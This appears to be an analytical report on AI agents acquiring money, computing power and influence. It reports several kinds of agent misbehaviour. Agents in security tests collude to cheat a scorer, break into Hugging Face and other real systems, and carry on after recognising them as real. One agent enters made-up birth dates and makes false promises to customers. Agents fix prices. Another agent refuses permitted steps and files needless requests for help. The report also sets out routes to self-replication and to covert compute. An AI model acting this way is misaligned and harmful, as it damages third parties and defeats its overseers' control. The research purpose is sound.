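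People gave Anthropic's vending-machine agent, Claudius, a great deal of help, although *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input". Claudius could not make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff stepped in when the two agents were about to agree to buy onions in January at a fixed price, a type of contract that a 1958 US law bans. They also stopped Claudius from hiring a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic's account mentions no charge for this help or for the model's tokens, and either could have turned a small profit into a loss.

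### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. In the second edition, some suppliers are dishonest, deliveries go missing and customers demand refunds, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs.

When Andon Labs launched this edition in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with about $5,500. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, more than ten times as much. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* ranks the later Claude Opus 4.7 first.

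In a competitive version, several agents run machines near each other and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a contest with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). The agents began to coordinate their prices when they learned that they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. A high balance may therefore partly reflect price-fixing, which is illegal in most real markets.

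All these models are older than the flagships of November 2026. The simulation also supplies the customers, so an agent can do well by finding cheap suppliers and bargaining with them, while a real shop first has to attract customers.

### A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a payment card. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna runs on a Claude model and that the founders are more interested in learning what agents can handle than in making money. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and manages the staff. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and filling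 the shelves.

The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it that spring, in a story Accounting Today carried as *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take in around $500 a day to cover its monthly expenses. Rent alone is about $250 a day. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. If that figure includes rent, rent accounts for about $30,000 of it.

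Luna was also a lax manager. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Employees arrived late 27 times without consequence. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. One employee told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgot things.

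The publicity also makes the sales hard to interpret. *On Running a Real Business*, an essay in Luna's name from the shop's thirteenth day, acknowledges that some customers come only because an AI runs the shop. An ordinary boutique with the same candles might well sell fewer of them.

An agent called Mona, powered by Google's Gemini, ran the café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 in about a month. Some of the spending was the ordinary cost of opening a café, but Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Andon Labs, which Willison (2026) quotes in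 *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeat orders on the limited amount of text that the model can consider at once. When an earlier order dropped out of that text, Mona had no record of it and could order the same thing again.

The Israeli news site ynet later reported spending of about $38,000 under Gemini 3.1 Pro, against $9,000 in sales. Andon Labs then moved Mona to GPT-5.5, which cut back the orders. ZenML puts the loss under Gemini at only $6,000, perhaps because that figure covers a shorter period or leaves out the set-up costs. All the accounts report that the café lost money.

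### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December, is the newest of these trials and the only one to use the models of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. Andon Labs banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

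All 15 businesses lost money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results by model:

| Model | Sales | Gross income | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Rescheck Desk, one of Fable's businesses, shows how much difference that might make. It sold four reports that builders need for energy permits, for $316 in total, and lost $134, so it must have spent $450.

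The breakdown of that $450 below uses a typical card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents per sale. The model's cost is based on Fable's prices in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which are $8 per million tokens read, $40 per million written, and 20 cents per million for text the model has already processed. The breakdown assumes the model rereads 18 million tokens, reads 2 million new ones and writes half a million.

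| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four reports sold | $316.00 |
| Stock | $0.00 |
| Card fees | −$10.36 |
| Advertising and other spending | −$439.64 |
| **Profit before model costs** | **−$134.00** |
| Model costs (18 × $0.20 + 2 × $8 + 0.5 × $40) | −$39.60 |
| **Profit** | **−$173.60** |

A report is a file, so selling one requires no stock, whereas a business that sold drain pumps at €31.50 each would spend a lot on stock. The simplest baseline, leaving the $1,000 in the bank, would have lost nothing. The agent still had $866 to spend at the end, before model costs, but all of it was Andon Labs' money.

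Advertising was the main problem. Every sale came through Google's search advertisements, and only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, Fable's five businesses would have made about 26 sales and taken in around $1,640, still slightly less than the roughly $1,710 they spent.

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent $65 per business on advertising and turned away a willing customer because it read the delivery rule too strictly. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service for a business, and filed 21 requests for human help. According to Faisal, the rules allowed none, though a person evidently did some tasks that Astra and Fable handed off. Neon did more on its own, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have.

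Few new businesses make a profit in their first three days, whoever runs them, so the trial is better evidence of the agents' mistakes than of what they could earn in a year.

### Why a year is harder than an afternoon

Fable 5.2 can write a good permit report, but it couldn't make a business out of selling them. METR's time horizon helps explain the difference. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. In the first half of 2026, METR estimated this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

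Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that many of the results fit a constant risk of failure, much like the half-life of a radioactive atom. If h is the horizon and t the length of the task, the chance of success is

P = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed at an eight-hour task 71% of the time, at a 40-hour task 18% of the time, and at a month's work of 160 hours about one time in a thousand.

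That would be too pessimistic for a shop, where few mistakes end the business. Claudius sold cubes at a loss and was still operating the next day. But such losses add up, and an agent that has lost track of its earlier orders may repeat its mistakes. METR's tasks are also easier than running a business in some ways. Most involve software, with a clear goal and a result that a program can score. A shop's agent may wait weeks to find out whether a price was right, and customers will try to talk it into a lower one.

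METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks. These estimates also predate the models in Andon Labs' December trial. A 16-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person 16 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for that long.

### Trading with real money

Trading needs no shelves, advertising or staff, and the result of a trade is usually clear within days. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures for 17 days in a contest called Alpha Arena. Crypto futures are bets on a coin's price that a trader can enlarge with borrowed money. The models received the same instructions and price data, and nobody intervened in their trades.

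| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

Together, the six models turned $60,000 into about $43,000. Bitcoin's price ended the contest close to where it started, so a trader who bought and held it would have beaten four of the six. The losing models mostly borrowed too much or traded so often that fees used up their money.

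Two of the six models made a profit, which is poor evidence of skill. If each model had an even chance of making a profit, at least two would do so 89% of the time. In a second round that winter, the models traded American shares. An early version of Grok 4.20 came first with a gain of about 12%, and most of the others lost money. The language models that traded on Kalshi also lost money on average.

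Researchers have reported much better results from tests on past prices, but the model's training data may have included those prices. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) showed that GPT-4o could recall stock index levels from before its training data ended, even when told not to use later information. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that the impressive returns of several trading agents disappeared in tests on dates after the model's training.

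Earlier studies had tested language-model trading strategies on a few well-known shares over short periods. When Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such strategies on more than 100 shares and two decades of data, the advantage over simple strategies shrank greatly. The models took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell.

None of this work covers the models of late 2026, which may trade better. But if a model had an advantage, many people could rent the same model, and their trades would soon move the price against them. The high-frequency firms keep their profits partly because nobody else can rent their equipment.

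### Freelance work

An agent could also sell its labour. In *SWE-Lancer* (2025), OpenAI's researchers gave models 1,488 programming tasks from the freelance site Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was credited with over $400,000. This is an estimate of what its output might be worth rather than income, because freelancers had already done the work and been paid. *LemonadeBench* (2026), another economic test for language models, nevertheless describes *SWE-Lancer* as a direct measurement of the economic value generated.

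The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, covers a wider range of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and games. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Human judges compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

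In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work for six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were worth $1,720 of a total of nearly $144,000 (1.2%), so Manus mainly succeeded at the cheaper ones. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts and a video far shorter than the client had asked for. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at nine projects (3.75%). Much stronger models have appeared since, so this score probably understates what agents could do by the end of the year.

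Even a high score would not show that an agent can earn a living as a freelancer, because the researchers chose the projects and supplied complete instructions. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price, ask about vague requests and revise the work until the client is satisfied. An agent can still be useful without finishing a project. If it does 80% of an animation in an hour and a person does the rest, the project counts as a failure in the index, but the person has saved a lot of time.

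### Haggling by agent

Economists expect agents to affect bargaining even if they never run businesses themselves. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues predict that agents will greatly reduce transaction costs, the costs of finding a trading partner, comparing offers, negotiating and making sure the other side delivers. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that companies exist largely because arranging every task through the market is expensive.

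The workshop owner would not spend an hour negotiating two euros off a drain pump, but an agent could do it for a few cents. She might also buy a used pump from another workshop, a trade too small for either of them to arrange today. Shahidi and colleagues also warn that if asking is free, sellers may receive far more enquiries than they can answer and may hide their prices more carefully. These effects could offset part of the savings.

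Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market, without real money, in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses to order meals or hire home repairers. When the search returned the right businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for their customers. With more options they often did worse, because they contacted only a few businesses and tended to accept the first reasonable offer. Replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as making a better offer.

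Prompt injection also led some models to send all their customers' payments to dishonest businesses, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. All the models tested were from 2025.

In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment in December 2025, Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees. Each employee received $100 and told an agent what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents posted offers and haggled over Slack without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees then handed over the items.

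In parallel runs of the market, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Sellers with Opus earned two or three dollars more per item than those with Haiku, and buyers with Opus saved a similar amount, which is more than a tenth of the average price of about $22. People with the weaker agent rated their deals about equally fair, so they apparently did not notice the disadvantage.

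Colleagues paid the $4,000 to each other, so it isn't income for the agents. The trades could still have left both sides better off, because each person chose what to sell. But getting a better price only moved money from one colleague to another. If everyone had used Opus, nobody would have gained from its skill at haggling, although they might have found more trades.

### Theft, and money that stays with the agent

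Stealing doesn't require customers or a good reputation. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out according to fixed rules, and a flaw in those rules may let a stranger take the money. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic reported that, in a simulation, three models had taken $4.6 million from copies of flawed contracts. Thieves had robbed the real contracts after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the thefts.

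The simulated profit was much smaller when the researchers did not choose contracts with known flaws. In a search of 2,849 recent contracts, the models found two new flaws worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 for the search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. Models have since improved, and the price of running a model of a given ability has fallen, so the same search would probably pay better now, including for people who look for flaws in order to repair them.

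In each trial with real money, a company supplied the funds and could take them back. Luna controlled far more money than Claudius, but only because Andon Labs had put $100,000 in its account. Stolen tokens would be much harder to take away from an agent if it alone held the key to the wallet. In the simulation, no agent kept anything, and the successful agents in the legal trials passed their gains to the companies that ran them.

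An agent that had to support itself would also have to pay for its tokens from its earnings. At the assumed model cost of $39.60 for 77 hours, Rescheck Desk's agent would need about $4,500 a year in profit to keep running. That is less than a tenth of a typical American salary, so an agent might be able to support itself without being very good at business, but it would first have to stop losing money.

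## Computing power, bought or taken

An agent that pays for its own tokens still depends on the company that runs its model. If that company closes the account, the agent stops, however much money it has.

Extra computing power also does more for an agent than for a person. If the workshop owner doubles her income, she still can't do twice as much work herself. An agent with twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of itself, or run the same copies somewhat faster. More copies help only if the work can be divided, but an agent looking for ways to earn money has many separate things to try.

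An agent can get computing power from its principal, by renting it, or by using someone's machines without permission.

### What the principal provides

Nearly all the agents described so far ran on computing power that a principal had supplied. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform didn't have to open accounts or pass identity checks, because the company had already arranged for the machines.

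Such allocations can be far larger than anything an agent has earned. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated their behaviour and gave much of the reading to other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that this work used about $400,000 in credits over six days, all of which OpenAI provided free. At $3 an hour per chip, that would rent a machine with eight AI chips for nearly two years.

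A principal can withdraw the computing power it has allocated to an agent at any time, but until then the agent may use it for something the principal didn't intend. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs appear to do ordinary work on a company's servers while doing something else, so they don't need to rent computing power.

### Renting eight chips for 30 days

To rent a machine, an agent needs an account and a way to pay. Providers usually ask for an email address and often a phone number. They may also check the customer's identity, which ties the account to a person or company.

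The provider then applies a quota, a limit on how many machines of each type an account can run. Large cloud companies often set it at or near zero for powerful AI chips on new accounts, and raise it on request. Once a machine is running, the provider watches for unpaid bills, complaints and signs of abuse, and can switch the machine off. Some smaller hosts accept cryptocurrency and ask fewer questions, but they too can end the rental.

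Even opening an account can be difficult. In one security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model needed a phone number to get an email address. It tried several ways to get money for the number and failed each time, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), but it eventually opened an email account without a phone number.

Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, is a widely used accelerator, a chip that performs an AI model's many calculations in parallel. Running eight of them for 30 days takes 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 chip-hours, which costs $17,280 at $3 per chip-hour.

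Actual H100 rental prices range from about $2 to $12 per chip-hour, according to Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, which cites a market median of $3.39. It appears on the site of Akash, which rents out H100s itself. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists Amazon's price for prepaid blocks of time, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives the price of one-year contracts.

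| Offer | Price per chip-hour | Eight chips for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $13,536 |
| Akash (Narahari) | $2.73 | $15,725 |
| Round figure used here | $3.00 | $17,280 |
| Market median (Narahari) | $3.39 | $19,526 |
| Amazon, prepaid (IntuitionLabs) | $5.97 | $34,385 |
| Most expensive eight-chip machines (Narahari) | $12.29 | $70,790 |

The lowest price in the table requires the longest commitment, a one-year contract that costs nearly $165,000 for eight chips.

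*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent economically self-funded when its expected revenue covers its operating costs, including running the model, storage and API fees. To rent the machine for $17,280 a month, an agent would need to have $576 a day left after its other expenses. A shop with a 20% profit margin would need $86,400 in monthly sales to cover that rent. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses took in $697.91 in 77 hours, enough to rent the machine for 29 hours if they had no other expenses.

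Simpler software can run on ordinary servers, which cost far less than eight H100s. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes programs that distribute files, rent servers with bitcoin and copy themselves onto those servers. A person starts the first program, and the copies inherit its economic settings. The researchers tested the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market, which can show that it works as designed but not how real hosting companies would respond to it.

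### Would a capable model fit?

A rented machine is of little use to an agent that has no model to run on it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their best models. An agent built on one of these models would have to steal the weights or switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

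A model's weights have to fit in the chips' memory. An H100 has 80 GB, according to IntuitionLabs, so eight have 640 GB. A model with 400 billion weights at one byte each would take up 400 GB, leaving 240 GB for the text that its running copies are working on. If each copy needs 5 GB for its text, 48 copies fit. Each would have to earn $360 a month, or $12 a day, to cover the machine's rent.

Capable open-weight models fit on such a machine. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, to run on a single 80 GB chip. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights. They take up slightly too much memory at one byte each but fit comfortably at half a byte each, usually with a small loss of quality. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and some newer ones may need a larger machine.

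An agent would probably become less capable if it switched to an open model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025.

Renting a machine wouldn't save much money either. At the model costs assumed for Fable's permit business, one agent would spend about $370 on tokens in 30 days, almost the same as its $360 share of the rent on a full machine. If the machine were half empty, each copy's share would double. The advantage of renting would be that the model's developer could no longer cut the agent off, though the company renting out the machine still could.

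### Testing the parts of self-replication

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working copy of an agent on other machines without human supervision. The copy has to include the model's weights, the program around it and the software it runs on.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tests the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its tasks cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on it and keeping that copy running. One task requires a model to pass an identity check for a financial service, and another to buy computing power from a cloud provider. The researchers used simulated payment and cloud services where they could.

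The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. AISI reports that two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They had more trouble installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machine.

A model that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating, because it has to complete every stage. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. It could try again after a failure, but each attempt would give someone another chance to notice.

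AISI concludes that a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate, but it doesn't claim that a model that can do all of them would succeed at the whole process. It considered the models of 2025 "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

Later work suggests models have moved closer to self-replication. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026, reports that models in tests broke into other computers and copied themselves, including along a chain of machines in different places. It warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release such agents deliberately. People might do this well before an agent replicates on its own initiative, since a person could supply the first machine and the weights.

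*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, is more cautious. It considers RepliBench weak evidence against autonomous replication, and a study by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, weak evidence for it. Neither study shows an agent replicating for long without help while also having to find resources and avoid detection. Both date from 2025, so the review may already understate what newer models can do.

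### The Hugging Face intrusion

In 2026 agents also entered real organisations' computers without permission. The best-documented cases happened during security tests, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

The largest case began in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that should have been isolated from each other began exchanging messages to find ways to cheat. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

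According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also used a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider. Because the rental was in the customer's name, the agents didn't have to pay or pass an identity check.

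Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It announced the attack three days later, still not knowing who was responsible, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, after an alert about other activity in its own systems.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Staff found the agents' improvised message board after an alert on 27 June but decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They shut the service down and resumed the security tests two days later.

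METR's numbers are estimates. Its researchers had to rely on agents to read most of the records, and they warn that the agents made mistakes, some of which the researchers may have missed.

### Anthropic's review and AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing company had left supposedly sealed machines connected to the internet, and the models had been told that everything they could reach was a simulation with no internet access.

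In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into one company's database, which held several hundred rows of real customer or business data. It continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the roughly one hour before the registry's security system removed it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

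The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of the month had noticed the intrusions.

AISI discovered its own case on 28 July. It had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately allowed internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

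General security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of AISI's machines, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun three days earlier. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

AISI's rate of one run in 12 is not comparable with Anthropic's much lower rate. AISI repeated one difficult exercise with open internet access, whereas Anthropic reviewed many different tests, most of which stayed within their limits.

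### What the agents kept

No agent in these incidents is known to have gained lasting computing power. The agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers for about two days and took control of 41 of them, but their models still depended on OpenAI's hardware. When many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, the attack slowed sharply, although Hugging Face didn't cut off access until the next day.

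Access and information lasted somewhat longer. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of the company's internal services. In AISI's exercise, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created. Even an agent that runs for only a few hours may therefore leave behind something that later agents can use.

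OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it reported having shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible, but six days later it found and stopped one more version, so it didn't at first have a complete list of what was running on its own machines.

The incidents don't show whether an agent could acquire computing power if it tried. These agents were trying to pass tests, and Anthropic says that none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. The agents were very good at getting into systems, but they didn't have to install a large model on someone else's machine and keep it running. That would be harder to hide than a stolen password, because the agent would have to move hundreds of gigabytes of weights and keep busy expensive chips that someone else was paying for and probably wanted to use.

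### Who has the chips

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta own a large share of the world's large-scale AI computing power, and a few specialised companies rent out much of the rest. They decide which customers to accept and can switch off a machine without first going to court.

An agent could rent a single machine without attracting much attention, but a large population of agents would be easier to notice. At 48 copies per machine, a million copies would need about 21,000 machines, which would cost $360 million a month to rent. An eight-chip H100 machine can draw around 10 kilowatts, so together they would need over 200 megawatts, enough for well over 100,000 American homes. Three hundred million copies, roughly Karnofsky's estimate, would need more than 60,000 megawatts, well above Britain's average electricity demand. More efficient chips and models would reduce these figures.

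Data centres on that scale are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and large grid connections. Epoch AI tracks many of the biggest through permits and satellite images, but the images can't show whose programs are running inside. Only the operator or its customers could see a small group of unauthorised copies in a large data centre, and only if they were monitoring their machines.

Supply is also tight for everyone. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a new data centre may wait years for enough power. SemiAnalysis reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, even though hardware usually gets cheaper with age and the H100 was already more than three years old. Rentals without a long contract had sold out for every type of AI chip, and customers who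 already had such rentals would not give them up.

In a shortage like this, an agent might have the money for eight chips and still find none to rent. It would be competing with companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, whose fundraising SemiAnalysis lists as one cause of the extra demand. Those companies can sign multi-year contracts and pay in advance, and they would mostly use the chips to train and run their own models.

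## Influence over people and over other agents

An agent with no money or computing power of its own could still get things done through people who have them. Influencing someone usually takes four steps: reaching them, being believed, changing what they think, and changing what they do.

Suppose a manufacturer has an agent promote its drain pumps by writing to 10,000 owners of repair workshops. Of these, 2,000 read the message and believe it, 200 decide the pumps are better than the ones they use, and 20 order one. Sales equal the number of owners reached multiplied by the success rate at each step, so an agent twice as good at changing minds would sell 40 pumps, but so would an ordinary one that reached twice as many owners. If every message lands in a spam folder, the agent sells nothing, however persuasive it is.

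### AI against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence is about changing what people think. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

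The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions, compared with a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Received the topics seven days ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 points |
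| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 points |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, and the most persuasive could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about a point, which could have been chance, and AI still beat them by 4.1 points when they came back for another experiment.

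AI's main advantage was how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Because the limit changed length and speed together, the result doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so a campaigner with a file of prepared answers might do better than the debaters.

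Making more claims persuaded people better, even when some were false. The total number of claims a group made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell who was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

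Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later. In this group, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

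Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech, in-person meetings, or persuaders whom the participants already knew and trusted. They also didn't test effects on votes or large donations. Experienced salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters. Within these limits, the result differs markedly from earlier work. A debating system from 2021 could not match professional debaters, and a 2023 review found AI no more persuasive than people on average.

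### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested how well AI could persuade people who hadn't agreed to take part in a study. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Users didn't notice that they were arguing with AI. According to The Decoder, the most successful version adapted its comments to the user and had a success rate of 18%.

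The Reddit accounts gained credibility partly through invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a moderator's complaint that they claimed to be a Black man and a survivor of sexual assault. Someone persuaded by such a story has been deceived about the evidence, even if the rest of the argument is good.

The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum is for discussion between people. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. A covert test does avoid one weakness of paid studies, whose participants know they are being observed. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404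 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

Outsiders can't properly check the 18% without a published paper. The forum's users have asked to hear opposing arguments, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. The experiment is better evidence that AI accounts can pass for people over months of ordinary posting.

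### Swarms of fake accounts

One person can run many such accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that

- keep lasting identities and memories
- pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen
- need little human supervision
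- can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts could be detected because they posted the same text at the same time. A swarm of AI agents could vary the wording and timing of its posts, making one operator's opinion look like the independent view of thousands of people. Since people often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, this could influence them even if no single post is persuasive.

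Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They also cite the campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which used fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes such a campaign cheaper to run but doesn't by itself widen its audience.

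### What measured campaigns achieved

Most recent campaigns had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude and that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. Six of the nine operations appear below.

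| Operator, according to Anthropic | Output or accounts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One person posting about Kenyan politics | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 |
| An Istanbul technology company, targeting Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts on X | 2 |
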